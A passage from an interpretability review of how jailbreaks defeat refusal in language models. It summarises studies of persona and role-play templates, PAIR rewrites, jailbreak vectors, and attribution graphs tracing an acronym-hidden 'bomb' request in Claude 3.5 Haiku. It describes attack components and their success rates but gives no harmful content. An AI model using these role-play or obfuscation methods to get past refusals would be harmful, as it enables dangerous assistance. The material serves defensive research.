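*HARC* lists among its findings that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model processes the prompt. The PAIR result in Llama does not fit this summary, because the refusal direction is active and the model answers anyway. (The paper's abstract is more careful: it says that attacks suppress either refusal or harmfulness.)

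PAIR appears to be a bypass, but only if the refusal direction still controls refusal at layer 27, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. The researchers focused on a layer where the harm and refusal directions are far apart. That separation helps distinguish the two signals but is little evidence of whether either one affects the output. Layer 27 is also too close to the output for Arditi and colleagues' selection rule, which allowed only the first 80% of layers.

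The most effective refusal direction seems to come from a much earlier layer. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) used Arditi and colleagues' method on the closely related Llama 3 8B and selected the direction from layer 12. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harm and refusal directions are most alike near that layer. The separation that makes PAIR look like a bypass is therefore weakest near the layer where the refusal direction probably matters most.

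The refusal reading could also reflect something other than refusal. The harmful and harmless prompts used to compute the directions came from different collections, so the difference between their averages may include wording and style, both of which PAIR changes. The researchers suggest that PAIR's rewrites resemble educational or safety-related questions, which would explain why the harm reading is below zero in nearly every layer of Llama. If the rewritten request looks harmless throughout the network, then the refusal mechanism may never receive a sign of harm, which is a simpler explanation than a bypass. The late refusal reading may then be a side effect of the new wording.

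To help decide between them, researchers could remove the refusal direction from layer 27 onwards and test whether Llama still refuses plain harmful requests. If it does, refusal doesn't depend on the direction in those layers, and the direction's activity there under PAIR is little evidence either way. If Llama stops refusing, and the direction is just as active under PAIR as for plain requests, the case for a bypass is much stronger.

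### Signals that return during the answer

The *HARC* researchers also looked for harm and refusal signals while the model was writing. They averaged internal states over the first 32 tokens of each answer and calculated two new directions:

answer harm direction = mean(harmful answers) − mean(harmless answers)

answer refusal direction = mean(refusals) − mean(harmful answers)

The researchers got harmful answers by ablating the original refusal direction so that the model would comply. The refusals were responses to the same requests, so subtracting one set from the other removes most of what is specific to the topic.

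Both signals returned strongly in answers produced by the persona prompt and PAIR, and these answers clustered with the model's responses to plain harmful requests. The signals were weaker in answers produced by code obfuscation, though these answers still differed from harmless ones. The answers grouped the same way in Qwen. The researchers took each reading at the token position where that type of answer peaked, so the results show that the signals appear at some point in the answer, but not that they stay high.

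A strong refusal signal is surprising in an answer that complies. The researchers explain that it arrives too late to change the answer's course. If so, one attack can involve both suppression and bypass. A persona prompt would first weaken the refusal signal. The signal would recover once the answer was under way, but something else would then determine the output.

However, part of the refusal reading may repeat the harm reading. In Qwen, the two answer directions have a cosine similarity of 0.69 at layer 27, so a vector of length 10 pointing along the harm direction would read 6.9 along the refusal direction. In Llama, the similarity is 0.27 and such a vector would read only 2.7, so overlap explains less of the refusal reading there.

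### Jailbreaks that make requests seem less harmful

Zhao and colleagues emphasise attacks that leave the harm signal in place, but Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery found that successful jailbreaks usually weaken it (*Understanding Jailbreak Success*, 2026, first released in 2024). They collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful prompts, and focused on four models that are fairly easy to jailbreak (two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B). To isolate the harm signal, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one that kept most of its words, then averaged the difference between the model's internal states at the end of the two versions.

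In most of the models, successful jailbreaks clearly lowered the harm reading along this direction, but the size of the drop did not match how well each jailbreak worked. Two of the largest drops came from a jailbreak that places the request among distracting tasks and one that asks for poems. In Vicuna 13B, these succeeded 79% and 33% of the time, while a persona prompt called AIM succeeded 97% of the time with a smaller drop. In Qwen, another persona prompt succeeded 96% of the time with a fairly modest effect on the harm reading. This resembles the persona result in Llama, where the harm reading stayed high and refusal fell.

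The types of jailbreak being compared differ in many other ways. A jailbreak could greatly reduce the harm reading and still often fail because its instructions confuse the model. Comparing successful and failed attempts of the same type would test more cleanly whether the drop in the harm reading affects success.

Ball and colleagues may also have picked up refusal in their measure of perceived harm. The end of the instruction can include the template marker that follows the user's text, where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal. Ball and colleagues recognised this problem and repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over every token of the instruction. They reached similar conclusions, but the drop in perceived harm was smaller in every model except MPT. Some of the original drop may therefore have been a loss of refusal, although perceived harm still seems to have fallen.

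To test whether this reduction helps jailbreaks succeed, the researchers calculated a jailbreak vector for each type, which is the average change in internal state when they add the jailbreak to a request. They subtracted these vectors, at a middle layer and every token, from attacks that had previously succeeded. They then took the harmfulness direction out of each vector, as in directional ablation, and tried again with what was left, the residual vector. If jailbreaks worked only by reducing perceived harm, the residual vector should do no more to stop them than a random vector. The share of attacks that still succeeded in five of their models was:

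| Model | Full jailbreak vector subtracted | Residual vector subtracted | Random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 58% | 80% |

Removing the harm component made the vectors much less effective in every model except MPT, where it made little difference. The remaining vectors still stopped more attacks than random ones did, so the jailbreaks also change something other than perceived harm. Ball and colleagues conclude that reducing perceived harm is a central mechanism in most of the models but not the only one. The results varied widely between jailbreak types, and subtracting a full vector could damage the model, lowering Qwen's score on a general knowledge test by up to 16 percentage points. In Qwen, vectors from early and late layers worked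 much less well than those from middle layers, which is another reason for caution about readings at layer 27.

Vectors from one type of jailbreak generally worked against other types, even when the prompts had little in common. The researchers take this as a sign of a shared mechanism. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for explaining each successful jailbreak individually, because different attacks may strengthen or weaken different concepts, and the same attack may work for one category of harm but not another. The two positions are compatible if jailbreaks share one component and differ in the rest, as the residual vectors suggest.

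### Attention heads that weaken and heads that persist

A signal can also weaken in some parts of a network while it persists in others. Yin and colleagues collected cases in which Llama 2 7B or Llama 3 8B refused a plain request but answered it under an attack such as GCG or PAIR. They then identified the attention heads that contribute to the refusal direction. In each model, about 20 heads, mostly in the first four layers, contributed less to refusal under attack. A similar number, mainly in layers 5 to 12, contributed more.

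The researchers tested the first group by shifting the heads' output away from refusal on plain harmful requests. Changing eight heads raised the share of harmful answers from about zero to 95% in Llama 3 and 82% in Llama 2. The same change to about 20 random heads raised it to only 4% and 10%. Weakening these few heads can stop refusals, though real attacks may also work in other ways. Restoring the heads' normal output during an attack would show whether the attack depends on them.

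Yin and colleagues also divided each head's contribution between the words of the original request and the text that the attack added. The request's words had similar effects on both groups of heads. Relative to harmless prompts, the added text lowered the first group's contribution by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the second group's by about the same amount. The drop suggests active inhibition, in which the early heads pick up something from the attack text that counts against refusal. If the added text had only drawn attention away from the request, its own contribution should have been close to zero. But the researchers chose these heads because they weakened under attack, and that selection would tend to exaggerate the effect.

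The signal that survives in the middle layers is also weaker than normal. Average activity in the heads there was 28% lower in Llama 3 and 44% lower in Llama 2 under attack than for plain harmful requests. Still, a detector that uses such activity and needs no training identified harmful requests better than the models' own refusals did. In Llama 3, it averaged 0.89 across ten sets of prompts, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.80 for the model's refusals.

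## How role-play prompts weaken the link from harm to refusal

In a role-play jailbreak, the harmful request is usually still stated plainly, surrounded by text that gives the model a role. The persona prompt in *HARC* left Llama's harm signal high and its refusal signal low, but it differed from the plain requests in length, style and instructions. In a more controlled study, Chowdhury and colleagues changed one part of the prompt at a time, then edited the model's internal state to test what each change did.

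### Matched requests and removable parts

The researchers took 520 harmful requests from the safety benchmark AdvBench and 400 from a second, HarmBench. For each, they wrote a benign counterpart with the same topic, grammar and output format. For example, a request for help getting into a neighbour's car might become one for help getting into your own. They placed both versions in four role-play templates with professional settings, such as security analysis and historical research. Each template adds the same words to both versions, so any difference in how the model processes them internally should come from the request.

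The study covered Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B. The models refused 41% to 99.4% of the plain harmful requests, depending on the model and benchmark. Under role-play, their average refusal rate across the four templates fell to between 0% and 10.4%.

Each template has three removable parts. The persona tells the model who it is, the scenario presents the request as part of a fictional situation, and the closing instructions set the task, the rules and the form of the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues tested all eight combinations on 457 of the harmful requests. Across every model except Qwen3, the average results were:

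| Parts added to the request | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

The remaining answers were neither refusals nor harmful, and included safe discussion and fragments with too little detail to help anyone. A model that stops refusing therefore doesn't always give a harmful answer. Prompts that combined a persona with a scenario had almost the same refusal rate as prompts that combined a scenario with closing instructions, but the second combination produced harmful answers 15 percentage points more often.

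No part of the prompt has much effect alone. The scenario and closing instructions add 5 and 13 points separately but 52 points together. A threshold can produce this jump even if the two parts don't interact inside the model. In the toy model, a plain harmful request has a refusal score of 1.6 and a compliance score of 1. If each part subtracts 0.4 from the refusal score, either one alone leaves it at 1.2 and the model refuses, but both together lower it to 0.8 and the model complies.

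The size of the jump also depends on how language models classified the answers. They marked about 16% of their classifications as uncertain. In the worst case, errors in the uncertain and in-between labels could erase the interaction, but adding the scenario to the closing instructions, or the closing instructions to the scenario, would still increase harmful answers.

### Measuring how much of the contrast survives

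To see what role-play changes inside the model, the researchers averaged the internal states over the request's tokens and, separately, over the assistant-start tokens. At each position and layer they calculated

contrast = mean(harmful requests) − mean(benign counterparts)

They did this once for plain requests and once for the same requests inside a template, then compared the two contrasts:

score = (role-play contrast · plain contrast) / |plain contrast|²

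A score of 1 means that harmful and benign requests differ as much as usual along the plain contrast, and a score of 0 means that they don't differ along it at all.

Suppose the plain contrast is (6, 2) at both positions, so its squared length is 40. If the role-play contrast is (5, 1) at the request, the score there is (5 × 6 + 1 × 2) / 40 = 0.8. If it is (1, −1) at the assistant-start tokens, the score there is (6 − 2) / 40 = 0.1. The second score is low because the role-play contrast is only 22% as long as the plain one and because it points in a different direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.45. The score is the product of these two numbers.

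The real scores were close to these. Chowdhury and colleagues separated the requests that a model stopped refusing under role-play from those it still refused, and averaged over the last quarter of the layers. Qwen3 refused nothing under role-play in this comparison, so the ranges cover the other three models:

| Benchmark and outcome | Score at the request | Score at the assistant-start tokens |
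|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, stopped refusing | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| AdvBench, still refused | 0.74–0.83 | 0.26–0.30 |
| HarmBench, stopped refusing | 0.79–0.85 | 0.17–0.25 |
| HarmBench, still refused | 0.76–0.85 | 0.35–0.40 |

The score at the assistant-start tokens differs depending on whether the model goes on to refuse, but the score at the request is about the same either way, so a loss of contrast at the request cannot explain which attacks succeed. Some templates left very few refusals to compare (only four for one template in Llama), but the difference at the assistant-start tokens remained when the researchers excluded small groups and measured every group against the same plain contrast.

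Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern safety-relay attenuation. The "relay" is a proposed link that carries the distinction between harmful and benign requests forward to the decision to refuse. The pattern fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harm at the end of the request, separately from refusal, which they represent at the assistant-start tokens.

### Other reasons for the score to fall

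Token order guarantees part of the result. Like an adversarial suffix, the closing instructions come after the request, so they cannot change the states at the request tokens, only those at the assistant-start tokens. The persona and scenario introduction come before the request and could have disturbed the contrast at the request tokens, so the high score is more informative about them.

Another difference was that, in Llama and the Qwen models, only the plain requests came with a one-line system prompt telling the model to be a helpful assistant. Removing that line might account for some of the change. Gemma's template accepts no system prompt, so the removal cannot account for its scores on AdvBench, which were 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the assistant-start tokens. The experiment with eight combinations used the same system-prompt setting throughout.

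More seriously, the fall may be a result of compliance. Late layers prepare the next word. After plain requests, the model is about to refuse the harmful version and answer the benign one, which alone should make the two states differ. Under a successful role-play prompt, it is about to answer both, so the difference would shrink whatever caused the model to comply.

Preparing the next word probably doesn't fully explain the low scores at the assistant-start tokens. When a model still refused the harmful request under role-play, it nearly always answered benign ones, just as it does without role-play, yet the score was only 0.26 to 0.30 on AdvBench. Results from a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, also count against this explanation. One template raised its rate of harmful answers from 2.5% to 34.2%, which left many refusals for comparison. Averaged over all layers, the assistant-start score was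 0.07 for requests the model answered harmfully and 0.17 for those it refused, while the request scores were 0.74 and 0.78. A fall in the last few layers alone could not produce an average as low as 0.07. Program-generated role-play prompts for the three smaller models gave similar all-layer scores, 0.88 to 0.94 at the request and 0.05 to 0.09 at the assistant-start tokens.

Qwen3 provides another check because it can write out its reasoning before it answers. In this mode it starts with reasoning whether or not it will refuse, so the first word should matter less. The assistant-start score was still only 0.07 on AdvBench and 0.01 on HarmBench, and the model gave harmful answers to about 90% of the role-play prompts. However, the contrast kept 38% to 46% of its plain length with reasoning on, compared with 20% to 27% with reasoning off, and was almost at right angles to the plain contrast.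 The model may therefore still distinguish harmful requests at these tokens in a form that the score misses. The measurement also comes before the reasoning starts, so it cannot show how the signal changes during reasoning.

### Putting the contrast back

Chowdhury and colleagues next tested whether the states at the assistant-start tokens affect refusal. For a repair, they added the missing part of the contrast to these states, in one layer of a model that was processing a harmful role-play prompt:

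repair vector = plain contrast − role-play contrast

In the example above, this is (6, 2) − (1, −1) = (5, 3). With the best layer and strength, the repair brought the refusal rate to 100% for every template in Llama. The best results ranged from 76% to 100% in Gemma and from 71% to 100% in Qwen2.5. In Qwen3, the repair raised the refusal rate by 100 percentage points for one template on AdvBench but by 0.2 points for another.

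They also ran the opposite test, subtracting the states' component along the plain contrast while the model processed plain harmful requests. At best, the model stopped refusing 96.8% of the requests it had refused before. They call this ablation, but their strongest results came from subtracting two to three times the component. Subtracting it once would delete it, as in directional ablation, whereas subtracting it twice reverses its sign, turning a reading of 5 into −5. The result therefore shows that pushing against this direction stops refusals, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally depends on the direction than a deletion would be. In Qwen3, subtracting two and a half times the component lowered refusals on AdvBench by only 6.4 points.

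Both tests also used the same requests to calculate the direction and to measure its effect, and the figures are the best from many layers and strengths. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore treat them as exploratory. Even testing the repair on new requests would not establish the cause, because the repair adds the same vector to every prompt, like the refusal vector in the toy model.

A later experiment was stricter. The researchers chose the layers and strengths on one set of requests and tested them on 258 others, although at least 230 of these had appeared in earlier stages of the project. They shifted the assistant-start states towards their average without the scenario, or without the closing instructions, in prompts that contained both but no persona. The table gives the change in refusals in percentage points:

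| Model | Scenario shift, harmful | Scenario shift, benign | Instructions shift, harmful | Instructions shift, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +59.2 | +33.5 | +33.1 | +2.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +74.6 | +87.4 | +31.9 | +34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +36.1 | +13.9 | +6.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | +13.9 | +0.3 | +37.5 | +6.9 |

In Gemma, both shifts raised refusals of benign requests even more than refusals of harmful ones, so they mostly made the model refuse more in general. The instructions shift in Llama was far more selective. Because it was the same vector for every request, the distinction between harmful and benign requests must have come from the model. So either role-play had not erased all information about harm by that point, or later layers could still retrieve it from the request.

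The shifts worked less consistently when the persona was also present. The scenario shift still cut harmful answers by 68 points in Gemma, but it had almost no effect in Qwen3.

### Three attention heads in Llama

To find out which components carry these effects, the researchers tested one template on Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each request with and without the scenario, keeping the closing instructions in both runs. They then copied the outputs of selected attention heads at the assistant-start tokens from the run without the scenario into the run with it.

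Replacing three heads in layer 15 cut harmful answers by 56.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 49.6 to 62.6, and raised refusals by 62.8 points. Two random groups of three heads from the same layer did not reduce harmful answers. A third cut them by 37.2 points, but it included one of the selected heads. Replacing the whole layer's attention output also cut harmful answers by 37.2 points, less than replacing the three heads alone, so other heads in the layer seem to have the opposite effect.

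This edit raised refusals of benign requests by only 0.4 points, so it was much more specific than the scenario shift. It copies each request's own head outputs, so a benign request receives benign outputs. It is harder to tell whether the edit preserves useful answers, because only 14% of answers to benign requests were useful before the edit, and 57% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant.

The reverse edit, which copied the heads' outputs from the run with the scenario into the run without it, had a smaller effect, raising harmful answers by 20.5 points. The closing instructions showed the same imbalance. Replacing the output of the MLP in layer 10 cut harmful answers by 33.3 points, while the reverse edit added 10.9. Replacing the outputs of three heads in layer 12 cut them by 29.5 points, while the reverse edit added 1.2. The toy model shows the same imbalance when an attack makes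 two mild changes at once, so this attack may also combine several changes.

Chowdhury and colleagues also looked for the route from these components to the answer. If the three heads act through a later component, restoring that component's role-play output should cancel some of their effect. On 32 requests, restoring the layer 15 MLP's output reduced the effect from 40.6 points to 28.1, but restoring the output of a control MLP in layer 16 also reduced it. They found no clearer route with the closing instructions, so they conclude that the components influence refusal but don't claim to have found a pathway.

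It is also unclear what the three heads detect. The researchers suspected that the heads distinguish carrying out an activity from analysing it. Copying the heads' outputs from requests to carry out an activity into requests to analyse it cut the rate of harmful answers by 44 to 59 points. But copying them between differently worded requests for analysis also changed the rate, lowering it by 12.5 points in one case and raising it by 25 in another. The heads also respond to wording, so the test doesn't isolate the distinction between carrying out an activity and analysing it.

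### Inhibition, missing input or bypass?

A pure bypass fits these results poorly, because it should have left the assistant-start score near 1. A competing answer may still contribute, since the closing instructions ask for a particular kind of answer and could directly make compliance more likely. Models sometimes refused with less than a third of the usual contrast, so the weaker signal can still produce a refusal, and the strength of the competing answer may determine the outcome in close cases.

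The simplest form of active inhibition, subtracting the same amount from every request, doesn't fit either, because the score measures the difference between harmful and benign requests. Suppose plain harmful requests have a value of 10 along the refusal direction and benign ones have a value of 0. If role-play subtracts 8 from both, the values become 2 and −8. The model may stop refusing, but the difference is still 10 and the score is still 1. A constant subtraction could lower the score only indirectly, for example through the way the model rescales its vectors. To produce a score of 0.1 directly, inhibition would have to act mainly on harmful requests, for example by subtracting 9 from their value and nothing from the benign one.

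Missing input is a simpler explanation for the same numbers. If only a tenth of the evidence of harm got through, harmful requests would score 1 and benign ones would still score 0. The loss would have to be partial, because some of the shifts restored refusal selectively. The cause could therefore be missing input, inhibition that targets harmful requests, or both, and a stronger competing answer could also contribute.

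The distinction between a reading and a contrast may also explain an apparent conflict over Qwen2.5 7B. *HARC* found moderate to high refusal readings in this model under a persona prompt, while Chowdhury and colleagues found almost no contrast under their templates. If a role-play prompt produced refusal readings of 8 for harmful requests and 7 for benign ones, the readings would be high but the contrast would be only 1. The two studies also used different prompts, which alone could explain the conflict.

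The weakening may begin with the character that the model adopts. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures how far a model's internal state has moved from its default assistant persona. In one conversation, a prompt that gave Qwen 3 32B a criminal role moved its state far from that persona. When the researchers capped the movement, the model still took the role but refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives. In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment, the persona text alone added only 4 points to harmful answers, so assigning a role is not enough by itself. But the scenario and closing instructions might also move a model away from its assistant persona. A change of persona would still have to weaken refusal, either by inhibiting it or by depriving it of input.

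As with adversarial suffixes, copying the heads' outputs cannot show whether the heads were inhibiting refusal or failing to pass on evidence of harm, because it reverses both effects at once. Researchers might be able to tell the two apart by giving the harmful role-play prompt the head outputs from the benign counterpart, again without the scenario. These outputs contain no evidence of harm, so they should not restore refusal if the heads normally supply that evidence. If refusal returned anyway, the heads had probably been inhibiting it, provided that the same edit did not also make the model refuse benign requests.

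Yin and colleagues' method of dividing a head's contribution between the request and the added text would provide another clue. They found signs of inhibition using a mixture of attacks, mostly in much earlier layers, so that result may not apply to these heads.

Researchers could also restore attention directly, using a defence proposed in *Attention Slipping*. It sharpens attention within the user's prompt, giving a larger share to the tokens with the highest attention scores. If this raised both the assistant-start contrast and refusals of harmful role-play requests, that would support the missing-input explanation. A failure would be harder to interpret, because under role-play the highest-scoring tokens might belong to the scenario, and sharpening would then increase attention to the scenario instead of the harmful request.

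## What attribution graphs show about the route to a harmful answer

The experiments described so far measured what an attack did to a signal that researchers had chosen in advance, such as the refusal direction. To build an attribution graph, researchers instead pick a word that the model produced and trace backwards to find which internal features made it more likely and what activated those features. The method can therefore reveal parts of a mechanism that nobody was looking for. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, used it to trace one jailbreak from the prompt to the point where the model stopped complying.

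### Building a graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method. They considered individual neurons too hard to interpret, because one neuron often does several unrelated jobs, so they trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using features. This network is a cross-layer transcoder. At each layer k it computes

feature activities: aₖ = f(Eₖ·xₖ)

estimated MLP output: ŷₖ = D₁ₖ·a₁ + D₂ₖ·a₂ + … + Dₖₖ·aₖ

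where x is the residual stream, E and D are matrices that training adjusts, and f sets any value below a threshold to zero. Each feature reads from one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones. Training penalises inaccurate estimates and large numbers of active features, which leaves roughly a hundred active at each token. Researchers then label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

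Using these features in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model, which is only a rough copy. In a small test model with 18 layers, it chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts, after the researchers had excluded the easiest ones. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer and token. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The researchers also freeze the attention patterns, so that every head attends exactly where it did in the original run. The corrected copy then gives the same output as the real model on that prompt, and the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

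edge = activity of the source feature × weight of the connection

Suppose a feature for a dangerous chemical has an activity of 4 and connects to a "harmful request" feature with a weight of 0.5. The edge between them is 4 × 0.5 = 2. A feature for instructions adds 1 and an error node subtracts 0.5, so the "harmful request" feature receives 2.5 in total. It becomes active if its threshold is below 2.5. The graph explains most of this input, but not the part from the error node.

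A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by keeping the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group similar features by hand. Researchers outside company laboratories can now compute these graphs too. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports computing them for open Qwen 3 models in anywhere from seconds to a minute or two.

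The graph describes the copy, so what it implies about the real model is a hypothesis. Researchers test it by suppressing or activating features in the real model and checking whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. The copy and the real model responded similarly one layer after such a change, but the differences grew over later layers. Some effects on intermediate features match the graph by construction, so changes in the model's answer are the most informative check.

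### How Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a plain request

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), using a transcoder with 30 million features. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In one example, they asked it for an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia. The model will advertise either product alone but refuses to advertise them together, because mixing them produces a toxic gas. Its refusals usually begin with "I", so they traced back from that word.

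In the graph, features for the two products activate features for the danger of mixing them. The danger features, together with features that mark the text as a person's request to an assistant, activate general "harmful request" features. Those activate refusal features, which make the model more likely to output "I".

To test the chain, the researchers suppressed groups of features in the real model by pushing their activations below zero. Suppressing the danger features weakened every later step, and Claude wrote the advertisement. Suppressing the "harmful request" features also stopped the usual refusal, but Claude wrote something closer to a public safety notice, since the danger features were still active. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model can recognise harm without refusing.

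The same example contains a different kind of inhibition from the one a jailbreak might cause, because it acted on another cautious response rather than on refusal. Features for warning the user were partly active, but the assistant and refusal features inhibited them. When the researchers suppressed the features for the human and assistant roles, Claude opened with a warning instead of its standard apology.

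The transcoder's weights are the same for every prompt, so Lindsey and colleagues could also look for connections beyond this example. They found features for particular harms, such as assassination and blackmail, upstream of a general "harmful request" feature. The specific features respond mostly to ordinary text, while the general ones respond to harmful requests in a conversation. Across graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts, several dozen features repeatedly influenced refusals and fell into loose groups rather than acting as a single switch. Yeo and colleagues found a similar link from specific to general features in Gemma and Llama.

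Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns about many separate harms in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects them to a new, general concept of a harmful request. Their evidence is that transcoders trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. This evidence is indirect, because it shows that such features are rarely active in pretraining text but doesn't establish when the model acquired them.

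### A jailbreak that hides the subject of the request

Lindsey and colleagues traced a jailbreak that hides the word "bomb" in the initials of a phrase. The user tells Claude to put the letters together and explain how to make one. Claude writes the word, starts to comply, and refuses after one sentence. When a user asks plainly how to make a bomb, Claude refuses at once. Features for "bomb" and "make" then combine to activate "make a bomb" features, which lead to the "harmful request" and refusal features.

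The graph for the first word of the jailbroken answer has no such path. Each word in the phrase separately made its own first letter more likely in the output, and no feature combined the letters into the word. Consistent with this, the model got the first three letters right and then misspelled the word about 10% of the time. This first stage is an extreme case of missing input, because the model had not yet worked out what the letters spelled and so had no evidence of harm to pass to the refusal components.

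Once Claude had written the word, it could process it like any other text, but it still didn't refuse. Features for bombs and for a request for instructions were now active, but the "make a bomb" features were not. Two features related to harmful requests or refusals were active at only about 30% and 10% of their levels for the plain request. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to attention heads failing to connect the subject to the request. If so, this second stage also lacked an input, in this case the connection between two ideas that the model already represented.

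They tested this by switching on one "make a bomb" feature at the token where the word appeared. The "harmful request" features rose to 70% of their level for the plain request, and the probability that the next word would be "I" rose from almost nothing to 85%. Claude then refused immediately. For comparison, they activated features for bombs in general at a range of strengths. Even at 50 times its normal activity, such a feature raised the "harmful request" features to only 22% of that level and the probability of "I" to 6%.

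This is a better test than adding a refusal vector because it supplies a specific piece of evidence and leaves the model to produce the refusal. An equally drastic change to a closely related concept was not enough to produce one. However, the researchers set the feature to ten times the activity it reached later in the same answer. In the toy model, raising harm evidence to ten times its usual value would overcome an inhibition of 1.2 as easily as it would repair missing input. Adding the feature at its normal strength would better distinguish inhibition from missing input.

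When Claude restated the task at the start of its explanation, both of the "make a bomb" features from the plain request became active, at about 80% of their usual levels, and the "harmful request" features now promoted a refusal. But the probability that Claude would switch to a refusal at this point was still only about 5%. Replacing one word of the hidden phrase with another that has the same initial was enough to make Claude likely to refuse here.

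This third stage looks like a bypass, since the model had recognised the request but another tendency determined the next word. The label is provisional, because 80% activity in the features for the subject does not show that the refusal signal had its usual strength. Claude became more likely to continue the answer as the sentence went on. One word later, it still broke off in about 30% of continuations, but after the first specific detail it almost always continued to the end of the sentence or clause.

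Claude refused at the start of the next sentence. The graph shows "harmful request" features combining with "new sentence" features to promote "However". Some refusal features inhibited that word and promoted "I" instead, so two ways of refusing were competing.

To test the role of the sentence break, the researchers set the "new sentence" features to zero. When they also froze the attention patterns, Claude still refused, usually starting with "I". When they let the attention patterns change, Claude continued to comply. The "new sentence" features therefore seem to permit refusal by changing the attention patterns, an effect that the graph leaves out. This complicates the earlier label, because if attention heads collect evidence of harm more effectively at a sentence break, then the failure to refuse mid-sentence came partly from missing input and partly from competition with the unfinished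 explanation.

### A refusal with a different cause

Lindsey and colleagues also tried a version of the prompt that spelled the word with spaces between its letters, and Claude refused it. They had expected this version to fall halfway between the plain request and the successful jailbreak, but its graph contained no features specific to making a bomb. The features for the word connected directly to those for harmful requests.

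Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports a follow-up test of whether the word "make" contributed to the refusal. If it did not, Claude should still refuse when "make" is changed to "detect". Claude did refuse this harmless question when the letters of "bomb" were spaced out, and its reply wrongly implied that the user wanted to create a bomb. It answered the same question when "bomb" was written normally or hidden in initials. Spacing out the letters had made Claude more inclined to refuse, so this failed jailbreak was not a weaker form of the successful one.

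The researchers could explain the reply's odd wording. Once Claude had written the opening of a refusal, the next words had to name something it would refuse to do, and the features for refusing and for the word "bomb" together promoted "creating". When they suppressed the refusal features, this effect disappeared and the reply correctly mentioned bomb detection.

The researchers could not explain why Claude refused in the first place. Tracing back from the earliest "harmful request" features led mostly to error nodes. They speculate that spaced-out letters resemble jailbreaks that Claude learned to refuse in training, but found no feature for disguised text to support this. They call the work preliminary, and it covers a handful of prompts. Still, the "detect" test does not depend on the graph being right, and it shows that two refusals of nearly the same request can have different causes.

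### What the graphs leave out

Error nodes make jailbreaks particularly hard to trace, because transcoders tend to be least accurate on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malicious code, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, that Claude refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace the refusal to its source.

Attribution graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they include what each attention head copied but not why the head attended to that position. For example, when Claude answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows it copying the letter next to 1945 but not how it picked out 1945 as the right answer. A graph could therefore miss most of how a jailbreak works if the jailbreak redirects attention, as adversarial suffixes appear to do.

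The graphs also show only active features. If an attack turns off a refusal feature, the graph omits both that feature and whatever turned it off. A graph of a successful jailbreak therefore can't show by itself that refusal was inhibited, and the lack of visible inhibition in the graphs of the hidden-word jailbreak is weak evidence that none occurred. Researchers can work around this by comparing two prompts and looking for features active in only one. Lindsey and colleagues did this when they checked how active the features from the plain request were during the jailbreak.

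The published examples are also selected. Lindsey and colleagues say that graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they use their case studies to show that certain mechanisms exist, not to estimate how common they are. Jailbreaks whose crucial step involves attention or silenced features are probably under-represented.

### Do jailbreaks reroute computation?

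In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of graphs to try to generalise beyond single cases. They conclude that successful jailbreaks send computation along different paths instead of suppressing safety features, which would favour bypass as the general explanation. However, their comparison cannot support that conclusion.

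They ran 30 pairs of prompts through Llama 2 7B. Each pair consisted of a benign request and a jailbreak attempt. For the benign graph's 20 strongest paths, they multiplied the edges along each path to get its weight, then averaged

rerouting = |weight under attack − weight for the benign prompt| / weight for the benign prompt

They also counted suppressed features, which were active for the benign prompt and less than half as active under attack. Four of the 30 attacks succeeded. Success correlated significantly with rerouting (0.461, p = 0.010) but not with suppression (−0.127, p = 0.503).

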